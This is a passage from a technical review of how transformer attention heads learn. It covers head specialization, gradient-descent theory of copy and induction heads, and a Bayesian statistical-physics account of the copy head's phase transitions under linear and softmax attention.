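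To explain this, they analyse a simpler task in which each group is a single position and the target is a vector instead of a token. They assume gradient flow on the average loss, uncorrelated inputs, attention that depends only on position, and patterns that have different strengths and do not overlap. If $h$ heads start out identical and slightly favour the strongest pattern, all end up attending to its position and each provides $1/h$ of the required output. If the heads instead start with small differences of size $\varepsilon$, the differences grow no faster than $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ for some constant $c$, so the heads stay nearly identical for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

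One head's value matrix then begins to learn the second pattern while the head still attends to the first position, which adds an error to the output. The other heads' value matrices cancel this error until the head's attention has moved. Yüksel and colleagues also saw this cancellation in a small transformer. Their proof that the head reaches the second pattern is more limited, because it assumes that the other heads adjust instantly and that the head's attention already leans slightly towards the new position.

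In experiments with identical heads, the network learned only the first pattern. Making the groups equally influential reduced the three stages to two. With smaller training sets, the networks went through fewer stages before they began to overfit, so the size of the dataset can change how many drops appear in a curve plotted against training time.

In a copy head, the pattern is one position back. If the previous token is the most informative one, several heads should learn to copy it before any of them learns anything else. That would fit Singh and colleagues' network, where three of the eight first-layer heads acted as copy heads, although their experiment doesn't show that the heads competed.

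Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, ask whether the moment of specialization is a true phase transition. In their task, one token at a random position contains a signal, and the network must find and output that token. The signal mixes several hidden directions, in proportions that vary from sequence to sequence. As the dimension $D$ of the tokens grows, the heads all learn the average signal in a time independent of $D$, but they begin to differ only after a time proportional to $\log D$. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$, these times were about 1 and 10. The logarithm appears, as in the escape from any saddle, because a random starting vector has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt D$ with a hidden direction, and exponential growth from there takes a time proportional to $\ln\sqrt D$. The heads then learn the directions one after another,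 starting with the one that varies most.

Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that, as $D$ grows, the specialization time divided by $\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)$ approaches the same constant in every run, where $\eta$ is the size of the initial weights. The change would then be perfectly sharp on that time scale, making it a phase transition in the strict sense, but in training time rather than the amount of data. At any finite $D$, the time still varies between runs with the random initial weights. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument and simulations, not a proof. The model leaves out value matrices and is trained on new data at every step, and the $\log D$ result assumes a weak average signal and small initial weights.

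## Gradient-descent theory for the full two-layer circuit

In the induction circuit, the copy head and the induction head are in different layers, and each is of little use without the other. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how gradient descent trains both at once. The paper proves that, in a simplified transformer, the output weight grows first, then the induction head's match, and finally the copy head. The whole process takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples in the context.

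### From thousands of weights to three numbers

Each input consists of $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again as a query. The network has to output the query's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. Each item comes with a random position vector, and its label comes with the same vector with the two halves swapped. A first-layer head can learn this swap and use it to find each label's item.

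Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences of eight pairs. Its final weights had a simple structure in which the first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query to what the first had retrieved, and the output layer passed on the label. They then designed a simpler network with one head per layer, a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to its input vector instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. With vectors of dimension $D$, this network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D=32$.

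A symmetry argument reduces these weights to 19 numbers. If we rotate all the items and labels in the same way, the data look statistically the same, so the average gradient stays the same. But rotating the inputs also rotates the gradient. Any block $G$ of the gradient that connects items or labels with one another must therefore satisfy

$$G=E^\top G E$$

for every rotation or reflection $E$. Only multiples of the identity matrix do. A block that connects items with positions must be zero, because flipping the sign of all the position vectors also leaves the data unchanged but turns $G$ into $-G$. Blocks that connect positions with positions can contain only the identity and the swap. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and the gradient never takes them out of it.

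The proof assumes gradient descent on the average loss over all possible inputs, but networks trained on ordinary random batches also ended up close to the predicted form. Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- the copy weight $c$, which makes each label attend to its item in the first layer;
- the match weight $m$, which makes the query attend to the label whose retrieved item matches it;
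- the output weight $w$, which passes the retrieved label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the loss dropped in much the same way, but slightly earlier. They correspond to the numbers Reddy put into a simplified model by hand.

### Why the delay grows with the square of the context

The theorem about timing covers a network in which only $c$, $m$ and $w$ are trained, all starting from zero. All input vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and no position can attend to itself. The query always belongs to the last pair, but the network can't use this because the position vectors are random.

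The last label has $2N-1$ positions before it. The share of its attention that goes to the right item is

$$p=\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+2N-2}$$

In the second layer, the right label gets a score of $mp$ and every other position gets zero. The query's attention to the right label is therefore

$$A=\frac{e^{mp}}{e^{mp}+2N-1}$$

While $c$ and $m$ are small and $N$ is large, gradient flow on the squared error gives approximately

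$$\dot w\approx\frac{1-w}{N},\qquad \dot m\approx\frac{w\,e^{c}}{2N^2},\qquad \dot c\approx m\,\dot m$$

The output weight can grow immediately because, even with uniform pooling, the correct label makes up $1/(2N)$ of what the second layer retrieves. Passing on the average is therefore slightly better than predicting nothing.

The match weight $m$ can grow only after $w$ does, and even then two factors weaken its gradient. First, the untrained copy head mixes only about $1/(2N)$ of the right item into the label's vector, which reduces the effect of $m$ on the right label's score by the same factor. Second, when attention is uniform, a small increase in that score raises the attention by only $1/(2N)$ times as much. Multiplying the two factors gives the $N^2$.

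The match can start before the copy head has learned anything because uniform pooling already slightly favours the right label. The untrained first layer gives each position an average of everything before it. An item's share of that average is largest at its own label, immediately after it, and shrinks at later positions as the average covers more tokens. The copy weight cannot start growing until the match does, because its growth rate contains $m$ as a factor: retrieving the right item helps only if the second layer uses it for matching.

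Muşat and colleagues say that a weight has emerged when it reaches 1/2. They proved that, for large $N$, the order is always $w$, $m$, $c$, with times of order $N$, $N^2$ and $N^2$. The approximate equations give these times:

| Number of pairs | Output weight reaches 1/2 | Match weight reaches 1/2 | Copy weight reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 260 | 450 |
| 32 | 22 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

Doubling $N$ thus doubles the first of the three times and roughly quadruples the other two. Muşat and colleagues also found quadratic growth when they trained the three numbers with different values of $N$.

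The circuit does not work yet when the last weight reaches 1/2. With 16 pairs, the copy head then gives the right item 5.2% of its attention, compared with 3.2% under uniform pooling, and the loss has fallen only from about 0.969 to 0.965. But the square also applies to the drop in loss. The equations imply $c\approx m^2/2$, so once $w$ is close to 1, $m$ grows at a rate of about $e^{m^2/2}/(2N^2)$. The drop comes after a time of roughly

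$$2N^2\int_0^\infty e^{-m^2/2}\,dm=\sqrt{2\pi}\,N^2\approx2.5\,N^2$$

This is the same integral as in the model with a single attention layer, with $2N^2$ in place of $\sqrt d\,T$. If the copy head were perfect from the start, one of the two weak factors would disappear and the match would take time of order $N$ instead.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the wait in their four-layer transformer grew so steeply with the number of pairs because learning each of two attention patterns depended on the other. The theorem also supports this explanation. In the theorem, this mutual dependence gives an exponent of 2, close to the 2.25 they measured, although their network used a different optimizer and learned its token embeddings.

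### What earlier proofs assume and show

Earlier proofs mostly train one part of the circuit at a time, which simplifies the mathematics but fixes the order in which the parts are learned. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used sequences of characters with the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, a few trigger characters each had a fixed successor, chosen at random for that sequence. The network therefore had to use general statistics to predict what followed most characters, and context to predict what followed a trigger. After a trigger and its successor had appeared once, a two-layer transformer predicted the successor with at least 95% accuracy, and a one-layer transformer with about 55%.

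"Birth of a Transformer: A Memory Viewpoint" shows that three gradient steps can build the circuit in a simplified network, first on the output matrix, then on the match, and then on the copy head. The embeddings are fixed random vectors, and each step uses the gradient averaged over unlimited data. Experiments that froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations support this order. The attention layers learned nothing until the output matrix had learned. After that, the match was easier to learn with the copy head frozen than the copy head was with the match frozen.

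*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) covers more general dependencies. In its task, each token depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change from one sequence to the next. If every parent is the previous position, the data are a Markov chain and the solution is an induction circuit. Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that gradient descent finds the parents and brings the loss to its minimum. The first layer then attends to each token's parent, wherever that is, so a copy head forms because of the dependencies in the data and not because the architecture prefers the previous position. The proof assumes sequences much longer than the alphabet and a network in which only the useful blocks of the attention matrices can change. Muşat and colleagues note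 that it also assumes training in stages, and they describe *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Siyu Chen and co-workers, 2024) as another study of layer-by-layer training.

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, asked how a network moves from fixed local rules to induction. Their network has to produce two outputs. One is the token two places before the last, a simple example of a 4-gram rule, which predicts the next token from the three before it. The other is the output of an induction head. They first train the copy head to completion, then start training the second layer. Its learning has four phases:

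- The network learns at least 99% of the 4-gram part and at most 1% of the induction part.
- The induction part stays on a plateau while its match weight grows exponentially from a tiny starting value.
- The network learns the induction part suddenly.
- Both parts converge to the exact solution.

The plateau's length is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+r)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{k^2}$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $r$ is the weight of the 4-gram part relative to the induction part, $\sigma$ is the size of the starting weights and $k$ is the strength of the match to be learned. Raising $r$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long, because the induction part then contributes less to the loss. The 4-gram part learns faster for another reason too. It depends on a single position weight, whereas the match depends on the product of a query weight and a key weight, and both start near zero.

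This plateau grows in proportion to the sequence length, not its square. That is consistent with Muşat and colleagues' equations, in which a finished copy head removes one factor of $N$, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Since the copy head comes first by design, the proof can't show which head would form first in normal training.

### A separate signal for each head

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a case in which the copy head has its own signal. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten possible tokens. Like Edelman and colleagues' networks, these transformers switched abruptly from counting single tokens to counting pairs.

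To explain the switch, Gibson and colleagues used the fact that renaming the tokens doesn't change the task. This led to a simplified transformer with eight numbers plus a set of preferences for relative positions. As in the item-label task, the important changes during the switch are in a copy weight $c$ and a match weight $m$. A rough calculation suggests that the plateau is a saddle point where neither weight can reduce the loss alone. A more careful one finds a small slope for each:

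$$\dot m\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \dot c\approx\frac{F}{3N}$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$ is roughly $\ln N$, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants that depend on the data. In the paper's setup, $F$ is about 0.08.

The match's slope arises as it does in the item-label task, because uniform pooling slightly over-represents the current token at positions that follow it. The copy head's slope arises instead because, in these random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the token before the current one. Attending one place back therefore improves the prediction directly, without any matching.

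To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last token of each sequence with a random one, which destroys that regularity but leaves most of the rest intact. The match weight still grew in proportion to time $t$, but the copy weight's growth changed from $t$ to $t^2$, as expected if the match has to develop first.

The time needed to form the circuit is proportional to $N/\ln N$ when the network predicts only the last token. Doubling the sequence from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies this time by about 1.8, compared with four in the item-label task. The difference probably comes from repetition. With ten possible tokens, the current one has typically occurred about $N/10$ times, so the useful share of positions doesn't shrink as the sequence gets longer. When the network predicts every token, as language models do, the theory gives about $2N/(\ln N)^2$. Simulations with plain gradient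 descent and relative position preferences agree with these formulas, but other optimizers and position codes introduce effects that the theory omits.

### Which head forms first

In all the experiments and equations above that don't fix the order in advance, the match develops ahead of the copy head. The order seems to be reversed in language models. In a small language model that Hoogland and co-workers followed through training, previous-token heads appeared before induction heads.

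Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. The theorem is about weights, and Bietti and colleagues also tested what the weight matrices had stored. In language models, researchers usually identify heads by their attention. The two can give opposite orders even in Muşat and colleagues' equations. Dividing the exact growth rate of $c$ by that of $m$ and integrating gives

$$c+\frac{e^{c}-1}{2N-2}=\frac{m^2}{2}$$

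which fixes how strongly the second layer attends at each stage of the copy head's development. With 16 pairs, the values are:

| Copy head's attention to the right item | Induction head's attention to the right label |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 81% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% |

So the copy head's attention pattern becomes visible first, although its weight was the last to reach 1/2. The score in the second layer is $mp$, so a large $m$ has little effect while $p$ is small. A previous-token head can therefore appear before an induction head in a language model without contradicting the theorem. But in these equations both patterns develop during the sudden drop, close together compared with the length of the plateau. If a copy head appears well before the induction head in a language model, the equations must be missing a relevant factor.

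The most likely omission is that copy heads have other uses. In the item-label task, retrieving the previous token helps only by making the match possible. In English, knowing that "in" came before "order" makes "to" a much better guess for the next word, and a model can learn this without an induction head. Wang and colleagues argue that such rules must be learned before induction, since the copy head already supplies the token the rules need. They chose a 4-gram rule for their own task to avoid this. Gibson and colleagues' experiment shows that even a weak direct use changes how the copy head grows, and the direct use should be far stronger in ordinary text. Şahin and colleagues suggest that copy heads also help join fragments of words, which would be another direct use.

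The theorem also makes matching unusually easy. A single number, $m$, improves the match for all items at once, whereas a language model may have to learn the match for each of thousands of tokens. Singh and colleagues found that adding classes slowed only the matching step. In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, learning was slower when the triggers changed from sequence to sequence, which they suspect was because the second layer had to store more tokens. But the theorem simplifies the copy head too. Bietti and colleagues' network had a separate code for each position, and it learned to link each position to the previous one much faster near the start of a sequence than further on.

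Starting from zero is probably less important. Random starting weights would give the copy weight a nonzero gradient at first, which it lacks when starting from zero. But $c$ grows only about $m$ times as fast as $m$ does, so with small random weights the match weight would usually still lead until $m$ reached about 1. The order would reverse only if the copy weight started well ahead.

### Competition with memorized answers

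In ordinary text, a model can predict many words from memorized pairs without using the context. The 2026 paper by Musat and colleagues extends their symmetry argument to such data. For a two-layer network with one head per layer, training now stays within 28 dimensions. Four numbers matter most: the three from before and one for memorized pairs.

The memorized pairs come first, and they weaken the signal for the induction circuit. Suppose that a fraction $f_r$ of queries are rare tokens with no memorized partner, and that a common token has an unusual partner with probability $f_v$, as when "Alan" precedes "Baker" instead of "Turing". Once the network has fully learned the usual pairs, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks by a factor of about

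$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

If both fractions are 10%, this factor is 0.19, so the circuit learns about five times more slowly, because only queries that memory gets wrong still provide a training signal. The result assumes a large vocabulary, orthogonal embeddings, and fixed value matrices.

If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in the context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large, as long as $b$ is small compared with the total number of pairs. Repetition could therefore partly offset the disadvantage of a longer context, as in the single-layer theory.

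Induction circuits can also compete. A three-layer network with one head per layer can build the circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The circuit with the largest starting weights doesn't always win. Large starting weights for the match between layers 2 and 3 can help the circuit in layers 1 and 2, apparently by suppressing the competing circuit in layers 1 and 3.

Gibson and colleagues found a similar race when they limited the number of different Markov chains in the training data. With few chains, the network memorized them all and used the context only to recognize which one it was seeing. With more than about 94, it formed an induction circuit without memorizing the chains first, though at intermediate numbers it gradually memorized them later in training. Near the boundary, some runs formed the circuit early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, even though they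 differed only in their random starting weights.

Two interventions suggest that the sharp boundary in data diversity depends on whether the network learns the memorization circuit or the induction circuit faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-token attention, without changing what the network could compute, the number of chains needed for induction roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, that number rose about tenfold.

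## The Bayesian theory of the copy head: setup and linear attention

Lavie and colleagues compare the most probable attention patterns for different amounts of training data, rather than tracking how a network's weights change during training, as theories of gradient descent do.

"Bayesian" refers here to how the network is trained. A prior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights before training, and the posterior combines it with how well each setting fits the training data. Other researchers use the word for what a trained model does with its input while its weights stay fixed. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model learns from examples in a prompt by inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner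 and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to take in a dataset and produce samples from the posterior of a standard statistical model. The samples were about as good as those from established methods. The copy head does the same thing on every input, without any inference of this kind, and the uncertainty in the theory is about which weights the network has.

The mathematical tools come from statistical physics, and Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) give a general introduction in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*. An earlier theory of this type, by Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024), covers attention in deep networks with many heads, but according to Lavie and colleagues it holds the attention patterns fixed. Another, in *A Phase Transition Between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, lets the patterns change, and its best solution attends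 either by position or by meaning. A theory of the copy head has to explain how attention comes to follow one particular positional pattern.

### The task and the network

Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from $V$ possible tokens. At every position, the network must output the previous token. The first position has no previous token, so its target is the last token of the sequence. For the input A B C D, the correct output is D A B C.

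The network has one layer and one head:

$$h^a = W_{\text{emb}}\,x^a + p^a,\qquad G^{ab}=\frac{h^a\cdot W h^b}{L\sqrt d},\qquad f^a = W_O\sum_b G^{ab}h^b$$

Here $x^a$ is a list of $V$ numbers with a one for the token at position $a$ and zeros elsewhere, $p^a$ is a vector that encodes the position, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors $h^a$. The matrix $G$ is the attention pattern. Because the attention is linear, the entries of $G$ can be negative and need not sum to one. The output $f^a$ should match $x^{a-1}$, and the error is the squared difference.

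The network has no MLP, no path around the attention layer and no constant term in its output, so the output is zero when $G$ is zero. The network can attend to later positions, which does no harm because the task does not involve predicting the next token.

A single matrix $W$ replaces the query and key matrices. Zhang and colleagues found that this simplification changes how gradient descent proceeds. It is harmless here because, as Lavie and colleagues show, separate matrices give the same prior over attention patterns when $d$ is much larger than $L$. In their experiments, $d$ is 10,000 and $L$ is 25.

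The prior gives every weight a normal distribution with mean zero, which favours small weights, as weight decay does in ordinary training. The theory assumes each target equals the network's output plus normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The larger $\sigma^2$ is, the less each training sequence counts relative to the prior.

### From weights to an action

A posterior over millions of weights is hard to interpret, so Lavie and colleagues turn it into a posterior over $G$ alone. They integrate out the weights by adding up the probability of all the settings that produce the same attention pattern.

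The first step is to integrate out the output weights $W_O$. For fixed $G$, the output depends linearly on $W_O$, so the problem is ordinary linear regression. Since $W_O$ is normally distributed, the outputs at all positions of all $P$ training sequences follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariance matrix $K_G$ measures how similar the outputs at two positions tend to be. Under the copy pattern, two positions have similar outputs when they have the same previous token, which is exactly when they have the same target. Uniform pooling gives all positions in a sequence the same output, even though their targets differ.

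When $d$ is very large, the random embeddings give two positions similar vectors to the extent that they hold the same token or have the same place in the sequence. The scores depend linearly on the score weights $W$, so $G$ also has a normal distribution, with covariance matrix $C_G$.

The action is the negative logarithm of the posterior. Apart from terms that matter little in the limit the theory considers, it is

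$$S(G)=\tfrac12\,y^\top\left[K_G+\sigma^2 I\right]^{-1}y+\tfrac12\,G^\top C_G^{-1}\,G$$

where $y$ lists all the targets and the second term treats $G$ as one long vector. The first term is small if the pattern makes the targets likely. The second is the cost of the pattern, and it equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest sum of squared score weights that can produce it. With 25 positions and five tokens, this cost stops depending on $P$ once there are two training sequences. The first term keeps growing with the data, so a pattern that is too expensive at $P=20$ can be worth its cost at $P=500$.

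To evaluate the first term, Lavie and colleagues replace the sum over the actual training sequences with $P$ times the average over all possible sequences. This approximation works well if the noise variance is much larger than the total squared error on a sequence. In their experiments the noise variance is 30, and a network that outputs only zeros has a total squared error of 25, so the condition holds loosely at best. $P$ and $\sigma^2$ then appear only as the ratio $P/\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise variance doubles every critical number of sequences. These numbers mark the point at which the data outweigh the prior, not how many examples it takes to work out the rule, which one or two noiseless sequences would nearly reveal.

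### Two numbers in place of a matrix

For 25 positions, $G$ has 625 entries, but the task treats most of them alike. Because the first position follows the last, every position has the same relation to the one before it. All the other positions hold random tokens that carry no information about the target, so there is no reason to prefer one of them to another. Lavie and colleagues therefore assume that $G$ has one value for the previous position and another for all the rest:

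$$G = \frac{u}{L}\,\mathbf 1+\frac{c}{\sqrt L}\,G^*$$

The matrix $\mathbf 1$ contains only ones, and $G^*$ has a one wherever a position attends to the position before it and zeros elsewhere. The theory's order parameters are $u$, the strength of uniform pooling, and $c$, the strength of copying. An exact average of the context has $u=1$ and $c=0$, while perfect copying has $u=0$ and $c=\sqrt L$, which is 5 for 25 tokens.

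With the weight variances in the prior set to one, the cost term becomes

$$\frac12\,\frac{L^2}{(L+V)^2}\left[V^2u^2+\frac{2V^2}{\sqrt L}\,uc+\big((L+V)^2-L-2V\big)c^2\right]$$

Lavie and colleagues found these coefficients by matching them to numerical results for sequences of up to 11 tokens, and did not prove them. The pooling coefficient is easy to check by hand. To give all pairs of positions the same score, the weights have to respond equally to every position. A share $s$ of this response can come from the $L$ position codes and the rest from the $V$ token embeddings, with a penalty of $Ls^2+V(1-s)^2$. The smallest possible penalty is $LV/(L+V)$. Queries and keys each contribute one such factor, which gives the coefficient $L^2V^2/(L+V)^2$.

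If there are few distinct tokens, pooling has a small coefficient because it can rely on the token embeddings. Copying can't rely on them because a token's identity doesn't determine its position, so each position needs its own link to the previous one. For $L=25$ and $V=5$, the coefficient is 17 for $u^2$ (pooling) and 601 for $c^2$ (copying).

### How a minimum can move

As $P$ grows, the shape of the action changes and its lowest point moves. Physicists classify such changes by how the lowest point moves, and they can show the main cases with short polynomials in a single order parameter $m$. The simplest is

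$$S(m)=\frac r2\,m^2+\frac14\,m^4$$

where $r$ falls as the amount of data rises. While $r$ is positive, the only minimum is at $m=0$. Once $r$ is negative, zero becomes a maximum, with a minimum on each side at $m=\pm\sqrt{-r}$. At $r=-0.01$ the minimum is at 0.1, and at $r=-0.04$ it is at 0.2. So $m$ rises steeply from zero but takes every value on the way. This is a second-order transition, or a continuous one in the terms of Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. A magnet does the same as it cools. Its magnetization is zero above a critical temperature and grows continuously below it.

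A first-order transition needs two minima that compete, as in

$$S(m)=\frac r2\,m^2-m^4+\frac12\,m^6$$

For $r$ between 0 and 4/3 there is a minimum at $m=0$ and one on each side of it. At $r=1$ the three minima, at $m=0$ and $m=\pm1$, are equally deep. As $r$ falls past 1, the best solution jumps from 0 to near 1 or −1 without passing through the values in between. Zero remains a local minimum until $r$ reaches 0, so a system that can't cross the barrier may stay there long after a better solution exists.

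To get a crossover, add a small constant push $h$ to the first polynomial:

$$S(m)=-hm+\frac r2\,m^2+\frac14\,m^4$$

With $h=0.01$, the lowest point is at about 0.01 for $r=1$, 0.22 for $r=0$ and 1.0 for $r=-1$. The order parameter grows a hundredfold, but it is never zero, and its behaviour doesn't change qualitatively at any value of $r$. On a graph with few data points, this growth could easily look like a transition.

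Strictly speaking, the two real transitions exist only in infinitely large systems. Kadanoff argues that the probabilities in a finite system come from a finite sum of exponentials, which varies smoothly with temperature or any other setting. A graph of magnetization against magnetic field gets steeper as the magnet gets larger, but it has a true jump only in the infinite limit. Kadanoff notes that no real object has a phase transition in this sense, although a block of iron comes close enough.

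In the theory of the copy head, the quantity that has to be large is a factor multiplying the action. Lavie and colleagues divide the variances of the attention and output weights and the noise variance by a number $\chi$. This leaves the lowest point of the action where it was but multiplies its depth, and the total factor is $\chi L$. If two minima differ in depth by $\delta$ before this multiplication, the posterior favours the deeper one by odds of roughly

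$$e^{\chi L\,\delta}\ \text{to}\ 1$$

For $\delta=0.01$, the odds are only 1.1 to 1 at $\chi L=10$, but about 1,800 to 1 at $\chi L=750$, the value used in the experiments (with $\chi=30$). Since $\chi$ describes the prior and the noise, the sharpness of the transition is partly a modelling choice. The number of training sequences, $P$, can stay finite because it corresponds to the temperature of a magnet, not its size.

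### Linear attention: pooling first, then copying

With linear attention, the network starts from no attention at all, $u=c=0$. Whether this is the best solution depends on the curvature of the action there. For small $u$ and $c$, the data term lowers the action by

$$\frac{P^2}{2V^2\sigma^4}\left[L(L+V)\Big(u+\frac{c}{\sqrt L}\Big)^2+(V-1)\big(u+\sqrt L\,c\big)^2\right]$$

The gain grows as $P^2$ because the covariance matrix compares every training sequence with every other one. The cost of a pattern does not grow, so each pattern eventually pays for itself. Setting the gain from $u^2$ equal to its cost, and then doing the same for $c^2$, gives two critical numbers:

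$$P_u=\frac{L\,V^2\sigma^2}{(L+V)\sqrt{(L+1)(L+V-1)}}$$

$$P_c=\frac{L\,\sigma^2}{L+V}\sqrt{\frac{V\big[(L+V)^2-L-2V\big]}{L+1}}$$

When sequences are much longer than the vocabulary and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $L$, $P_u$ is proportional to $V^2$ and $P_c$ to $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$. If $\sigma^2$ stayed fixed, $P_u$ would fall as sequences got longer, and $P_c$ would grow only as $\sqrt{LV}$.

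Lavie and colleagues give the values 23 and 322 for their experiments. The formulas reproduce them with 25 positions, five tokens, a noise variance of 30 and weight variances of one, although the paper doesn't state the last of these. Keeping the noise per position the same gives these values for other sizes:

| Sequence length | Vocabulary | $P_u$ (pooling) | $P_c$ (copying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 23 | 322 |
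| 25 | 10 | 72 | 457 |
| 50 | 5 | 26 | 930 |

A larger vocabulary mainly delays pooling, and longer sequences mainly delay copying. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies $P_u$ by 3.2 rather than 4, because the number of tokens (ten) is not small compared with the number of positions (25).

The transition at $P_u$ is a true second-order transition. Flipping the signs of both $u$ and $c$ leaves the action unchanged, since the output weights can flip too. Below $P_u$ the best solution is zero, which the flip doesn't change. Above $P_u$ two solutions with opposite signs are equally good, and the network has to end up in one of them.

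Copying does not get a transition of its own. If the action were also unchanged when only $c$ flips its sign, $c$ could stay at exactly zero until its own critical point. That symmetry is only approximate, because the action contains terms in which $u$ and $c$ are multiplied together. Once $u$ is nonzero, these terms act on $c$ like the push $h$ in the third polynomial. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified action whose mixed term is $-Juc$. If $r_c$ is the curvature in the copy direction, copying then starts out as

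$$c\approx\frac{J\,u}{r_c}$$

So $c$ is nonzero as soon as $u$ is, and it grows quickly when $r_c$ becomes small. 322 is where $r_c$ would reach zero if the network were still at $u=c=0$. The network leaves that point well before then, so 322 is only an estimate of where copying takes over.

Finding the minimum of the full action numerically, with the settings of the experiments, shows how smooth the change is:

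| Training sequences $P$ | Pooling strength $u$ | Copy strength $c$ | Weight on the previous token, relative to any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | no attention |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.006 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 800 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 16 |

Even at 800 sequences, $c$ is far below the value of 5 for perfect copying. But linear attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, so larger output weights can make up for weak attention, and the last column is the one that matters. It shows attention to the previous token increasing relative to the other tokens at every step, most quickly between 300 and 800 sequences. The loss accordingly falls fast at small $P$, levels off while the network pools, and falls again more slowly as it starts to copy. With softmax attention, the same theory predicts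 a single first-order jump.

### Where the first transition is

Lavie and colleagues place the second-order transition in their trained networks at $P\approx100$, more than four times the predicted 23. But in the caption of their main figure they describe $P=100$ as lying after the transition, and in an appendix they say that attention leaves zero at about 20. They trained networks at 20, 60 and 100 sequences but at no values in between, so the results can't locate the onset precisely. According to the action, $u$ is already 0.14 at 25 sequences and 0.37 at 60, and it increases little after that. Most likely, pooling is well established at 100, and the theory's prediction of 23 is right or nearly right.

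Lavie and colleagues compare this stage with the one in which Edelman and colleagues' transformers predicted from how often each token had occurred in the context. The attention pattern is the same, but it is less clear that pooling helps for the same reason. In the formula for the gain, the part with the factor $L(L+V)$ comes from the average target, which is $1/V$ for every token regardless of the sequence. For 25 positions and five tokens, the coefficient of $u^2$ is 754, and this part accounts for 750 of it. The network's output has no constant term, so the network has to use attention even to learn that each token is correct one time in five. Learning this lowers the squared error per token from 1 to 0.8. Knowing how often each token occurs in the sequence lowers it further only to 0.77.

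Subtracting the average from the targets, or giving the network a constant term that could learn it, would remove this incentive. The same action then predicts that attention stays at zero until about 242 sequences, when a pattern appears that already gives the previous token 1.7 times the weight of any other. The transition would still be second-order, but the long stretch of almost pure pooling between 23 and 300 sequences would be gone. In this setting, the early pooling stage therefore results mostly from how the network has to represent an average, and is only slightly a first step towards using the context.

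## The Bayesian theory of the copy head: the jump under softmax attention

With softmax attention, the most probable attention pattern stays close to uniform pooling until the training set has nearly 300 sequences. It then jumps to a pattern in which each position gives the previous token several times as much attention as any other token. Lavie and colleagues use the same task, prior and noise as for linear attention, so the softmax alone causes the difference.

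### One order parameter instead of two

A linear head can pool weakly, pool strongly or not attend at all. A softmax head always has a total weight of one to distribute. If a position gives the previous token a weight $\alpha$, the other $L-1$ positions share $1-\alpha$. In terms of the two order parameters for linear attention, this means that

$$u=1-\frac{c}{\sqrt L}$$

so the strength of copying, $c$, fixes the strength of pooling, $u$. Only one order parameter is left, and $\alpha$ itself can serve as that number. For 25 positions, it is 0.04 under uniform pooling and 1 for perfect copying.

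Softmax attention removes the early transition that linear attention goes through. A softmax network averages its context by default, so it doesn't have to learn to attend before it can output the average target, as a linear network does. The symmetry behind that transition also disappears, because softmax attention weights can't change sign.

The prior applies to the scores that go into the softmax. Adding the same amount to all the scores in a row changes nothing, so only the gap $\Delta$ between the previous token's score and the others matters:

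$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+L-1},\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{(L-1)\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

### What a copy weight costs and what it gains

Written in terms of $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, with the small terms that Lavie and colleagues drop for long sequences, the action is

$$S=\frac{\chi L}{2}\left[k\,\Delta^2-\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{V-1}{V}\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{L-1}+\frac{V\sigma^2}{LP}}\right],\qquad k=1-\frac{L+2V}{(L+V)^2}$$

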